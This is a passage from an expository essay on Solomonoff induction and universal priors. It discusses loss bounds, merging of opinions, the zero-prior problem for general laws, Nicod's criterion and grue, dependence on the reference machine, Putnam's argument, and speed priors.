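Hutter admits that it looks odd to expect more trouble on day 2^20 than on the day before, but finds it "not completely absurd". Programmers expected major software faults on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early human embryo follows the powers of two. These are fair examples of processes that change at simple counts, but each has a natural starting point, whereas nobody knows exactly how many times the sun has risen. Hutter suggests averaging over the possible lengths of the record, which smooths out the spikes. That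 seems right, so the spikes matter mainly when the forecaster knows where the count began.

### The loss bound

The finite sum for a run of 1s is a special case of a bound that holds for every hypothesis in the mixture. Suppose a forecaster who gives the actual next symbol a probability p pays −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 then costs one bit, and 1/1024 costs ten. The successive probabilities multiply to ξ(x), so the total cost to the mixture of predicting x is −log₂ ξ(x). By dominance, ξ(x) is at least w(μ)μ(x), and therefore

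−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) − log₂ w(μ).

The first term on the right is the loss, in bits, that the hypothesis μ would have had on its own. The mixture's loss exceeds this by at most −log₂ w(μ) bits, or K(μ) bits if the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). Sterkenburg stresses that the inequality holds on every sequence, so it needs no assumption about where the data come from.

If μ is the true process, averaging over the data it generates gives

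the sum of μ(x) log₂[μ(x)/ξ(x)] over all strings x of length n ≤ −log₂ w(μ).

The left side is the mixture's expected excess loss over n observations, and the right side does not grow with n. When μ outputs a single fixed sequence, its own loss is zero, so the bound applies to the mixture's total loss.

If "always 1" is the true program in the three-program mixture, the mixture's total loss is log₂(1537/1024), or about 0.59 bits, nearly all of it on the second observation. If the true program is the one that switches after a thousand 1s, the total loss is log₂ 1537, or about 10.59 bits. The mixture again loses about 0.58 bits on the second observation, then nothing on the next 998, then about 10 bits when the program switches. The total loss equals the bound in both cases, but the bound does not show when the loss will occur.

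A similar argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the forecaster always guesses the likelier symbol. Each time the guess is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the whole record falls by at least half. If the true program determines every symbol, that probability never falls below the program's weight. If that program is 20 bits long, the forecaster therefore makes at most 20 wrong guesses, however long the sequence.

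For processes that involve chance, Hutter shows that the expected sum of squared differences between the square roots of the mixture's probabilities and those of the true ones is at most K(μ) ln 2 over an infinite sequence. The sum in a single run is unlikely to be much larger, because the chance of exceeding the bound by c is at most e^(−c/2), which is under 1% for c = 10.

The guarantee extends to decisions in which each step brings a loss between 0 and 1. The square root of the mixture's expected total loss is at most √(2 ln(1/w(μ))) larger than the square root of the expected total loss of a forecaster who knows μ. For a 20-bit hypothesis, this difference is at most about 5.3. If the forecaster who knows μ loses 10,000 in total, the mixture loses at most about 11,080. If that forecaster loses a million, the mixture loses at most about 1% more. According to Hutter, no other computable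 prior with a short description improves the bound by more than a constant over the universal weights, and for most hypotheses a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

These results are excellent for someone who will make many predictions, but much less useful to someone with a fixed record and one important prediction to make. Hutter acknowledges that the total bounds give no guarantee on the next instance.

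A bound on future loss helps in some cases. Suppose a picture contains a million bits of information and repeats forever. The original bound allows nearly a million errors, but after the first copy, a short program can describe the rest. Hutter's future bound replaces K(μ) with K(n) plus the length of the shortest program for μ when the machine can also read the record so far. After the first copy, it therefore allows only a few more errors. The future bound helps much less if the true program outputs a thousand 1s and then switches. The first few hundred 1s contain almost no information about the switch, so the bound stays close to its original size.

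### The merging of opinions

The loss bound deals with one symbol at a time. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that predictions also converge for whole futures, including claims about infinitely many observations, such as "every later day will be dry". Their theorem measures convergence by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two forecasters give to the same event.

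The condition, called absolute continuity, is that every event with probability 0 under the mixture also has probability 0 under the true process μ. If it holds, with μ-probability 1 the total variation distance between the mixture's and μ's forecasts of the future tends to 0 as data accumulate. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) puts it, people with different priors who agree on which events have probability zero eventually give similar probabilities to all future events.

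The proof is short when μ generates a single fixed sequence. The mixture's probability for the sequence so far never rises and never drops below w(μ), so it converges to a positive limit. Once it is close to that limit, the mixture assigns the entire rest of the sequence a probability close to 1. When μ is random, the ratio of ξ(x) to μ(x) takes the place of this probability. The ratio almost surely converges to a positive limit, so further data eventually hardly change it.

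In the three-program example with "always 1" as the truth, the distance is 1/1025 after two 1s. It stays there until observation 1,001, when it drops to zero. The theorem guarantees that the distance eventually vanishes, but not that it shrinks steadily.

Dominance implies absolute continuity, so the universal mixture merges with every computable measure, even if the process changes over time. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to environments that contain other learning agents, whose behaviour changes as they learn. They still need a grain of truth, meaning the mixture must give positive weight to the true process or at least dominate it.

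Good guesses do not require merging. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares two forecasters, one who believes a coin lands heads a third of the time and one who believes it does so a quarter of the time. Both always guess tails, so they make the same errors, but their probabilities never converge. The thesis also considers a coin whose chance of heads is an incomputable number. The universal mixture does not merge with this coin but still predicts it well, because the mixture includes coins with rational chances arbitrarily close to the true one.

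*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) gives the Bayesian interpretation of "with μ-probability 1", in which the first forecaster believes that the second's forecasts will converge to their own. Absolute continuity is a natural condition on this reading, but less so when nobody holds the beliefs in question. Convergence with μ-probability 1 also allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that the predictions of any two universal mixtures fail to converge to each other on some sequences, even though each mixture dominates the other.

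### Cases that the true process never produces

Both results concern data drawn from the true process. In the formula for expected loss, each string x counts in proportion to μ(x), so a string that μ never produces contributes nothing, whatever the mixture would predict after it.

Suppose again that "always 1" is true. After the record 1, 0, the three-program mixture would predict a 1 with certainty, because only the alternating program would remain. If that program were replaced with another four-bit program that prints a 1 and then 0s forever, the mixture would predict a 0 with equal certainty. This would not change the loss bound or any prediction that the forecaster will actually make.

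Suppose that the process presents the two functions from the start of the section with only the inputs 4, 8 and 11, forever. Both functions then give the whole infinite record the same probability. If the first takes 10 bits and the second 30, the odds remain about a million to one in favour of f(0) = 0, even if the second function is the true one and f(0) is 9. The forecaster may predict every output perfectly and merge with the true process while being almost certain of a false value for f(0). The theorem covers all events in the future record, but the value of f(0) is not one of them if the input 0 never appears.

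A mistake about a rare input, unlike one about an impossible input, can add to the loss, though this may take a long time to happen. If the input 0 comes up once in a million observations on average, it will almost surely come up eventually, and the mixture will then lose about 20 bits because of its mistake. Until then, the mistake adds only about 0.00002 bits to the expected loss per observation. The mixture can therefore have a very small average loss while assigning a probability near 1 to the wrong answer about a rare case.

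An agent's own choices can make some cases impossible to observe, since it never sees the results of actions it does not take. *Exploration Potential* (2016) notes that an agent can learn the value of the policy it follows without its model of the environment converging to the truth.

If no observation will ever distinguish two hypotheses, the mixture's answer depends entirely on the lengths of their programs. A reference machine on which the second function had the shorter program would give more weight to f(0) = 9, and no amount of data from those three inputs would change the answer on either machine.

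## General laws and the choice of programming language

A general law makes a claim about every case, including those that nobody will ever observe. No number of observations can rule out every rival to "All ravens are black", because the first exception may always come later. Several respected priors give such laws a probability of exactly 0, which no evidence can raise because Bayes's rule only multiplies a hypothesis's weight.

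### The zero-prior problem

Laplace's rule, from the early nineteenth century, is the classic case. It treats each raven as a random draw from an infinite population in which an unknown fraction is black, and starts with all fractions equally likely. After n black ravens and no others, the next one is black with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took the sun to have risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the chance that it would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

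The answer looks reasonable for the next case but not for all cases. After n black ravens, the probability that the next k are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After a thousand black ravens, this is about 1/2 for the next thousand and about 1/1000 for the next million. It tends to 0 as k grows, so the law that all ravens are black has probability 0 after any finite number of black ravens. Hutter points out that assuming a finite population hardly helps. If there are a million ravens, the law has a probability of about 1/1000 after the first thousand, and it gets close to 1 only when observers have seen most of them. Ornithologists are far more confident than that, although they have seen only a tiny fraction of all ravens.

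Carnap's inductive logic has the same problem. His confirmation function, as Hutter presents it, adds a constant α to the count for each colour, so after n black ravens the next is black with probability (n + α)/(n + 2α). Laplace's rule is the case α = 1. For any positive α, the chance of an exception at the next step falls only about as fast as 1/n, and these chances add up to infinity, so an exception somewhere has probability 1. Setting α to 0 goes too far the other way, since a single black raven then makes the next one certain to be black.

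One solution is to settle for approximate laws. Under Laplace's prior, the claim that at least 99% of ravens are black has a probability above 99.99% after a thousand black ravens. Another is to reserve part of the prior for the strict law. Suppose half of the prior goes to the hypothesis that the black fraction is exactly 1, and the other half is spread evenly as before. After a thousand black ravens, the strict law has a probability of about 99.9%. The chance that the next raven isn't black is about one in a million, compared with one in a thousand under Laplace's rule.

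Fractions other than 1 are also special, such as 1/2 for a fair coin and 1/6 for each face of a fair die. Hutter generalizes this by giving every computable fraction θ the weight 2^(−K(θ)), which leads back to the universal prior.

In a universal mixture, every computable law has positive weight from the start. Take the law that a sequence contains only 1s, and write 1^∞ for the infinite run. The law's probability after n 1s is

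ξ(1^∞ | 1^n) = ξ(1^∞) / ξ(1^n).

After n 1s in a row, the probability that every later term is also 1 equals the prior probability of an endless run of 1s divided by the prior probability of n 1s. Under Laplace's rule, the numerator is 0. In a universal mixture, it is at least the weight of the program that prints 1s forever. The denominator falls towards the numerator as n grows, so the ratio rises towards 1. The merging theorem gives the same result for laws that leave some of the data open, such as a law about ravens in a record that also contains apples. If a computable process never produces an exception to such a law, the law's probability tends to 1 with probability 1.

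The last part of the rise is extremely slow. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, note that the doubt left after t observations is at least a fixed multiple of 2^(−m(t)), where m(t) is the smallest K(n) for n ≥ t. This doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to 0. For example, the number 10^(10^100) has a short description, so programs that put the first exception there keep a noticeable weight for as long as anyone could observe ravens. Predictions about the next raven are much less affected, because such a distant exception makes no difference to them.

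### Laws as logical sentences

A program that obeys a law must also predict everything else in the record, whereas a logical sentence can state the law alone. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, put the prior on sentences and ask when it can confirm general laws. They prove that it can confirm all suitable laws exactly when it meets two conditions:

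- The Gaifman condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, requires the probability of "every raven is black" to equal the limit of the probabilities of "the first n ravens are black".
- The Cournot condition, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, requires every sentence that could be true to have positive probability. "Could be true" here means true in some model where any two different functions differ on something that the language can name.

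The proof again uses the fact that the law's probability after n confirming cases is its prior probability divided by the prior probability of those cases. The Gaifman condition makes the denominator fall toward the numerator as n grows, and the Cournot condition keeps the numerator above 0, so the ratio approaches 1.

One natural-looking prior gives "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on an independent probability of 1/2 each. The next raven is then black with probability 1/2 whatever came before, and it is certain from the outset that some raven is not black. Hutter and colleagues found no simple local rule that avoids these failures for constructions that use only sentences without "all" or "some". A prior must deal with general sentences directly, even if its user only wants to predict the next raven.

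They prove that priors meeting both conditions exist for any language with countably many symbols. Like the universal mixture, these priors cannot be computed exactly, because no program can decide which sentences have a suitable model. The two conditions require only that a law's probability be positive, and do not make that probability depend on anything like program length.

The choice of language also affects whether observations can confirm general laws. In the logic that Hutter and colleagues use, the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on name every natural number. If the logic also had an operator for phrases such as "the number such that...", the numerals would no longer cover all the names, and observations could not confirm laws about all natural numbers, even in the limit.

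### Black ravens that count against the law

The French philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that seeing an F that is a G always supports the hypothesis that all Fs are Gs. Carl Hempel derived from this the paradoxical result that seeing a green apple supports the hypothesis "all ravens are black". This hypothesis is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple is a non-black non-raven, so by Nicod's criterion it supports the second statement. If equivalent statements have the same support, it also supports the first.

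Leike and Hutter represent each observation by one of four symbols, for a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven and a non-black non-raven. The law is the set of all sequences without a non-black raven. Both ways of stating it pick out the same set, so they always have the same probability. Nicod's criterion, however, fails. Their example is a universal mixture with almost all its weight on three sequences:

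| Sequence | Obeys the law? | Weight at the start | Weight after a black raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-black non-ravens forever | yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| black ravens forever | yes | 1/4 | about 1/2 |
| one black raven, then non-black ravens forever | no | just under 1/4 | about 1/2 |

The small remainder goes to an ordinary universal mixture, so the whole mixture is also universal. The law starts with a probability of about 3/4. Observing a black raven lowers this to about 1/2 because it rules out the law-abiding sequence that had the most weight.

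The example uses a specially chosen reference machine, but the effect does not depend on it. To prove this, Leike and Hutter sort the programs that fit the record so far into five groups and follow the weight of each through one observation:

- A: programs that obey the law and predicted this observation wrongly
- B: programs that break the law and predicted it wrongly
- C: programs that obey the law and predicted it correctly
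- D: programs that will break the law later and predicted it correctly
- E: programs that had already stopped producing output

Programs in group E never print a non-black raven, so they count as obeying the law. The observation changes the law's probability from (A + C + E)/(A + B + C + D + E) to C/(C + D). Cross-multiplying shows that the probability falls exactly when AD + DE is greater than BC. In the example, AD is about 1/8 and the other two products are close to 0.

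If the record consists of green apples forever, the mixture eventually becomes almost certain of the law that all ravens are black. On any reference machine, a black raven at a late enough point would still lower the law's probability. It would refute the programs that had predicted apples, which held nearly all the weight, and leave only programs that depart from the pattern at exactly that point. A fixed fraction of the remaining programs' weight belongs to those that later print a non-black raven.

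In an unbroken run of black ravens, the unnormalised mixture lowers its probability for the law infinitely often, even though that probability tends to 1. This happens because some programs stop printing. A program can print black ravens for as long as it keeps finding a short description of the current position, and get stuck at the first position that has none. It needs to contain only a simple starting number, whereas a program that prints something else at that position has to specify the position itself. At such positions, the programs that have just stopped greatly outweigh those that have just made a wrong prediction, and the next black raven removes the stopped programs from the law's support.

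Normalisation removes group E. Leike and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture lowers the law's probability only finitely many times on any computable sequence that obeys the law. On some incomputable sequences, it still does so infinitely often. When the data involve chance, the products on the two sides can shrink at the same rate, and the outcome may depend on the reference machine and the observations.

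Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's criterion for this, and illustrate its failure with an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random turns out to be a black raven, which is about ten times as likely in the second world. If the two worlds were equally likely before the draw, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 1/2 to about 1/11.

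Good's example is a convincing case against the criterion as a universal rule. It also undermines the standard Bayesian reply to Hempel, which accepts that a green apple supports the law, but only very slightly because there are so many non-black things. That reply assumes that black things are about equally common whether or not the law holds, and whether this is true depends on the prior. But Good's example does not justify the repeated drops during a run of black ravens. These drops occur because the unnormalised mixture counts a program that has stopped as supporting the law, which looks more like a flaw in the mixture than a discovery about evidence.

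### The invariance theorem

All of these results hold for every reference machine, but the size of a law's weight does not stay the same from one machine to another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Here c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters that let each machine run the other's programs. When an object's complexity is very high, c is negligible relative to it.

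A change of machine can make one hypothesis's program c bits longer and another's c bits shorter, so it can change their odds by a factor of up to 2^(2c). If the constant c is 100, the factor is about 10^60.

The order in which someone picks the machines and the data also matters. Sterkenburg notes that if two machines are fixed first, the complexities per symbol they assign to a sequence converge as it grows. If the sequence is fixed first, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference between its two complexities arbitrarily large, along with the ratio of the probabilities that two universal mixtures give it.

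Even so, the theorem gives universal weights an advantage over some older priors. Laplace's prior treats all combinations of category proportions as equally likely, so it depends on how an observer sorts the data. With the categories "black" and "not black", the first raven is black with probability 1/2. If the observer splits "not black" into "white" and "coloured", the probability becomes 1/3. Universal weights still depend on the choice of language, but Hutter shows that they change by at most a constant factor under any such regrouping that a short program can carry out.

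### Green and grue

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised an example that shows what can happen within that limit. An emerald is "grue" if it is among the first thousand that anyone examines and is green, or if it is not among them and is blue. If people have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green, those emeralds are also all grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but the first implies that emerald 1,001 is green and the second implies that it is blue.

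How complicated a word looks depends on the words a speaker starts with. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" to an English speaker because its definition mentions a number. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", so that it applies to blue emeralds among the first thousand and green ones after that. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a number to define "green", which would mean grue for the first thousand emeralds and bleen after that.

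Programs have the same symmetry. Write 1 for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one. An ordinary machine has a short command that prints 1s forever. Another machine can have a short command that prints a thousand 1s and then 0s forever. Both can be universal. With invented program lengths, the comparison looks like this:

| | Ordinary machine | Grue machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program for "all green" | 10 bits | 30 bits |
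| Program for "all grue" | 30 bits | 10 bits |
| Odds of green to grue at the start | about a million to 1 | 1 to about a million |
| Same odds after a thousand green emeralds | about a million to 1 | 1 to about a million |
| Loss on emerald 1,001 if it is green | almost none | about 20 bits |

Changing the built-in command reverses the odds, and the thousand observations cannot correct them. The user of the grue machine is therefore very confident that the next emerald will be blue.

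If people keep examining emeralds, the grue machine's predictions eventually become correct. Its program for "all green" has 30 bits, so if all emeralds are green, at most 30 of its predictions will be wrong in total. A machine can have a bad command for one date or several, but no fixed machine can keep producing wrong predictions about the same simple law. This is less reassuring for an agent that chooses its own observations, because a badly chosen machine can lead the agent never to make the test.

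### Attempts to fix the reference machine

Judging a machine's simplicity requires a language for describing machines, so requiring a simple machine does not rule out one with a command for grue. Such a machine looks contrived, and Hutter expects interpreters between natural machines to be of reasonable size, but the grue machine has a short description in its own language. In 2006, Markus Müller tried to avoid this problem by letting universal machines emulate one another at random, so that machines that are hard to emulate would get little weight. Müller proved that this process has no stationary distribution over all machines, so it cannot determine a prior.

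Theorists could instead agree on one machine in advance, which would at least stop them from choosing a machine to suit a favourite hypothesis after seeing the data. Hutter relies on a similar agreement to answer the problem of old evidence, which is how a Bayesian should weigh a theory that is newer than its evidence. For example, astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it. Hutter gives a theory the weight 2^(−K), whether or not anyone already knows the evidence. Copying the evidence into a theory makes the theory longer, and the resulting loss of prior weight offsets the gain in fit.

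Keeping the machine fixed preserves that penalty, which would disappear if someone could add the evidence to the machine as a built-in command. But a fixed machine is not necessarily a good one. Two communities that had settled on the two machines in the table would still disagree about emerald 1,001, and neither would have a reason within the theory to change its mind.

Hutter also appeals to background knowledge. He accepts that predictions can be arbitrary when the record is shorter than a typical interpreter. But forecasters know much more than one short record. They can put everything they know, y, before the record x and predict from M(yx), or they can give y to the machine as an extra input, which changes the weight of a hypothesis ν to 2^(−K(ν | y)). Either way, the choice between reasonable machines should matter less.

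Appealing to background knowledge is the most useful of the defences, because past failures of similar hypotheses can count against a new one. For instance, if rubies and sapphires did not change colour after their thousandth examples, programs that predict such a change for all gems have lost weight. But two complete programs that agree on all the background knowledge and on the emeralds observed so far keep their prior odds. If the chosen machine allows a late colour change for emeralds alone to be written briefly, the program with that exception can still receive more weight.

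Sterkenburg is sceptical of attempts to find an objective prior. The convergence theorems support every universal mixture equally, so an argument for one reference machine must rest on something else, and it will then look much like an argument for a particular inductive bias. He also thinks that advice to approximate the universal mixture gives almost no guidance, because any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation.

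The philosopher Sven Neth raised a related dilemma in 2023, which Sterkenburg summarises. Defenders tend to answer the complaint that the mixture is incomputable by appealing to computable approximations. They tend to answer the complaint that it depends on the choice of programming language by noting that different mixtures almost surely converge to the same predictions when a computable process generates the data. But computable approximations do not have this guarantee, and the predictions of two approximations may differ forever, so defenders cannot combine the two answers.

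These objections seem to refute the claim that the prior is objective about a single untested case. They do not undermine the long-run guarantees, but those guarantees help only with questions that future data will settle.

### Putnam's argument and hypotheses with no weight

Changing the reference machine changes the weights of the hypotheses but not which hypotheses have nonzero weight. Hypotheses outside the class have weight 0 on every machine. Putnam's argument against Carnap explains why a universal method cannot add them all.

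Putnam required a prediction method to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern. No method can do both, because always choosing the symbol to which a computable method gives the lower probability produces a computable sequence whose pattern the method never picks up. The same construction rules out a computable mixture over all computable measures.

The universal mixture meets the first requirement by giving up the second. Sterkenburg uses a variant of the argument to show that a computer cannot even approximate the mixture's predictions from below. Suppose it could. A program could then write 1s until its lower bound on the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, write a 0, and start again. Each run of 1s would end, because if it continued forever, the mixture's probability for another 1 would approach 1 and the lower bound would eventually pass 1/2. The whole sequence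 would therefore be computable, yet the mixture would give the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences. The same arguments apply to more powerful classes of predictors, so the problem recurs there.

An opponent that knew the mixture's exact predictions and always did the opposite could not be a program. No hypothesis in the class would therefore describe it exactly, and the mixture would predict its moves no better than a fair coin would.

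Giving a true hypothesis no weight often does little harm to forecasts. The loss bound holds on every sequence, so the mixture still forecasts well as long as some short computable predictor works well on the data. For instance, Laplace's rule works well for a coin whose chance of heads is an incomputable number.

This suggests a way to defend the class without assuming that nature is computable. People can use only computable methods, so it might be enough to do about as well as the best of those. Sterkenburg considers this the more promising defense but finds that it fails too, because the mixture is not itself a method that people can use. He concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction.

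Ebtekar and colleagues are less concerned about what the class leaves out. A procedure that keeps revising its forecasts, and reaches the right ones only in the limit, could predict the opponent's moves where the mixture fails. But it would have to wait for the slowest programs of a given length to finish, and this time grows faster than any computable function. Since nobody could wait that long, the procedure is a weak objection to using the mixture as a standard for real predictors, though it is still a good objection to calling the mixture "universal".

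### Background knowledge as an oracle

Ebtekar and colleagues also offer the most developed version of the defence from background knowledge. They give the reference machine an oracle tape, q, which programs can read as they run. The tape holds everything an observer can look up, such as a snapshot of the web. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q produces output that starts with x.

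A hypothesis then has a high weight if it is easy to reach from the observer's position, or information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it if the web is available. Similarly, if q contains an interpreter for a convenient language, a program only needs to point to it, so the choice of the underlying machine matters much less.

Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor whose program is p. It uses a measure of how much the rival's program reveals about the data:

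I(p : x) = log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)],

where M^(p,q) is the mixture with access to both p and q. On every finite record x, the loss of M^q exceeds the rival's loss by at most I(p : x) bits, plus a constant that depends only on the machine. The proof is short. A mixture that can read p dominates the predictor that p describes, and reading q as well costs it at most a constant. The rival's advantage over M^q is therefore no greater than the advantage of being able to read p.

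A rival with next year's football results in its program can beat M^q by a wide margin. A rival with a long program full of random bits usually cannot, because those bits contain no information about the data. The older bound uses the length of the rival's program, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

A second theorem limits how much of this information a predictor can be expected to contain. If a procedure of r bits, with access to q and random bits, writes a predictor p, then the expected value of I(p : x) is at most r plus a constant, for any data x. A short procedure therefore cannot be expected to produce a predictor that does much better than M^q, although it may occasionally make a lucky guess.

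Neither theorem determines what colour the next emerald will be. If it is blue, the predictor that expected grue does better than M^q, and by the first theorem it succeeded because it had information about the data that q did not make easily available. If it is green, the predictor had no such information. Nobody can calculate I(p : x) before the emerald is observed. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this limit and guarantee only that no realistic alternative will do much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict accurately.

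The oracle does give "green" an advantage, because people have used the word much more than "grue". A snapshot of the web contains Goodman's definition of grue, so a short program can find it, but "green" is even easier to find. Goodman's own solution also relied on past use. He held that when people extend predicates to new cases, they are right to prefer the ones with the better record. People who had always sorted their emeralds into grue and bleen would have a different q, and both theorems would hold for them too.

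## Limits on running time

The universal mixture is uncomputable, but some of its probabilities are harder to approximate than others. Leike and Hutter rank them on the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale from logic. The probability of a whole record, M(x), is one step above the computable, because a program can approximate it from below. The probability of the next symbol given the record is a step higher, because no program can approximate it only from below or only from above.

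The universal mixture is limit computable, meaning that some program's estimates converge to it. Such a program is an anytime algorithm, because its user can stop it at any moment and get a provisional answer, though with no guarantee of how close the answer is. The normalised mixture's probabilities are also limit computable, both for whole records and for the next symbol.

The measure mixture, which counts only programs with infinite output, is not even limit computable on some reference machines. For example, a program might print a 0 each time it finds another pair of primes that differ by two. It counts towards the measure mixture only if there are infinitely many such pairs, and running the program for any finite time cannot settle that. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) treats limit computability as the minimum for an ideal meant to guide practical work. The ordinary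 mixture is limit computable, though its user may have to wait an extremely long time for a good forecast.

### Removing slow programs or shrinking them

Slow programs cause the wait, so one remedy is a hard time limit. A theorist might allow n³ steps for the first n symbols and ignore every program that takes longer. This makes the mixture computable, because no program can read more bits than it has steps, so a computer can run every program up to the limit. But a program that exceeds the limit has a weight of 0, which no evidence can raise.

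*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) discusses a hard limit that Vladimir Vovk proposed in 1989. Vovk admits only hypotheses that compute their probabilities within a fixed polynomial time and read only about log n bits of their program for a record of n symbols. The resulting predictor also runs in polynomial time. But its user must choose the polynomial in advance, and there are always larger polynomials that admit hypotheses it cannot predict.

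A time penalty avoids that choice. It keeps every program but gives less weight to the ones that take more steps. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, Kt, sets an exchange rate between length and time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of the steps p takes to print x) over all programs p.

Doubling a program's running time raises its score as much as adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a score of 20, and so does a 15-bit program that takes 32 steps. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because once a search has found a program with a score of 20, only programs shorter than 20 bits can score lower, and each must finish within a known number of steps.

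The rate at which Kt trades program length for running time comes from a search method, also Levin's, that works in phases. In phase i, each program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i − length) steps, so a program that is one bit shorter gets twice as many steps. There are half as many programs of the shorter length, so every length gets the same total time. The string x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number.

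In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned these phases into a prior. He started from a postulate that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be proportional to 1/t. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so he gave it half the weight:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−i) S_i(x) over all phases i,

where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p that print x in phase i. This is the speed prior.

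A person could sample from the speed prior by tossing a coin. If the first head comes on toss i, the program gets a time budget of 2^i steps. Further tosses supply the program's bits as it runs, and each bit it reads halves the time remaining. The output is whatever the program has printed when the time runs out.

### Counting length once or twice

Filan and colleagues rewrote the speed prior without the phases. A program that takes t steps to print x first succeeds in a phase numbered about length + log₂ t. It contributes 2^(−phase) × 2^(−length) there, and all later phases together only double this. Up to a constant factor, then,

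S(x) = the sum of 2^(−2 × length of p) / (steps p takes to print x) over all programs p that print x.

A program's length counts twice, once through the phase and once through the weight within the phase. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that counts length only once, in which each program contributes 2^(−length)/time.

The variant still satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, in the sense that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Every program that contributes to them takes more than t steps, so its weight includes a factor of at most 1/t, and the remaining factors add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality.

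| | Original speed prior | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a program | 2^(−2 × length)/time | 2^(−length)/time |
| Data with a proven logarithmic bound | sequences that a program prints in polynomial time | the same, and chance processes with probabilities that a program can estimate in polynomial time |
| Time to approximate it, for any record | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to approximate it on a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

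The second row concerns D, which limits the expected extra loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true process. If that forecaster's expected loss is L, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, the variant's expected loss exceeds L by at most 2D + 2√(LD). D stays below a constant for the unrestricted mixture but can grow for the variant, though no faster than a multiple of log n.

The logarithm comes from the penalty on running time. If a program needs n³ steps to print n symbols, the penalty divides its weight by n³, which is equivalent to adding 3 log₂ n bits to the program's length, or about 60 bits after a million symbols. When the true process determines every symbol, L is 0 and the number of errors grows only logarithmically. In the worst case, the extra loss is of the order of √(n log n).

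The original speed prior has no such guarantee for data that involve chance. A record of n fair coin tosses usually has no program much shorter than n bits, and counting those bits twice gives the record a probability of about 2^(−2n) instead of 2^(−n). The proof then allows an extra loss of about one bit per toss, which is too much to guarantee anything. Filan and colleagues suspect that the bound itself fails here, but they leave the question open.

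The variant predicts more kinds of data but takes much longer to compute, because of long programs that finish quickly. After k phases, the remaining programs can add at most 2^(−k) to the original speed prior, but might add about 2/k to the variant. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the last. Getting the remainder below a millionth takes 20 phases for the original and, by this bound, about two million for the variant.

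Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on every record. The proof is Putnam's argument with polynomial-time programs in place of computable ones. Filan and colleagues point out that the unrestricted mixture has the same limitation, since each of these priors can predict a class of sequences only if it is itself outside that class.

### A change of weight without a test

Suppose that program A has 20 bits and takes n steps to print n symbols, and that program B has 10 bits and takes 2^n steps. Both fit the data so far, and they disagree only about some later symbol. By length alone, B has 1,024 times the weight of A, and the ratio stays there for as long as the two agree. Under the variant, the ratio of B to A is

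1,024 × n / 2^n.

| Symbols so far | Steps for A | Steps for B | Odds with the time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 512 to 1 for B |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 to 1 for B |
| 13 | 13 | 8,192 | 1.6 to 1 for B |
| 14 | 14 | 16,384 | 1.1 to 1 for A |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 51 to 1 for A |
| 30 | 30 | about a billion | about 35,000 to 1 for A |

The example ignores the time needed to read the programs. A overtakes B at the fourteenth symbol, even though both have made the same predictions and no observation has counted against either. Under the original speed prior, B starts with a larger advantage because length counts twice, so A doesn't overtake it until about the twenty-fifth symbol.

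A time penalty breaks the earlier rule that two hypotheses keep their prior odds until they give different probabilities to something observed. It changes the weight of untested hypotheses without evidence, and the effect gets stronger as the record grows. If A and B first disagree about symbol 31, a forecaster who uses the variant will be almost certain that A is right.

The change can be interpreted as ordinary updating. B's running time doubles with each symbol, so its contribution halves, just as it would if, under B, the record had an even chance of ending at each symbol. Every new symbol would then be evidence against B. This interpretation is correct in Schmidhuber's coin-tossing version, because the time budget may run out at any point. But someone who doesn't think that the data come from a computer with a limited budget has no reason to treat the arrival of another symbol as evidence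 against B.

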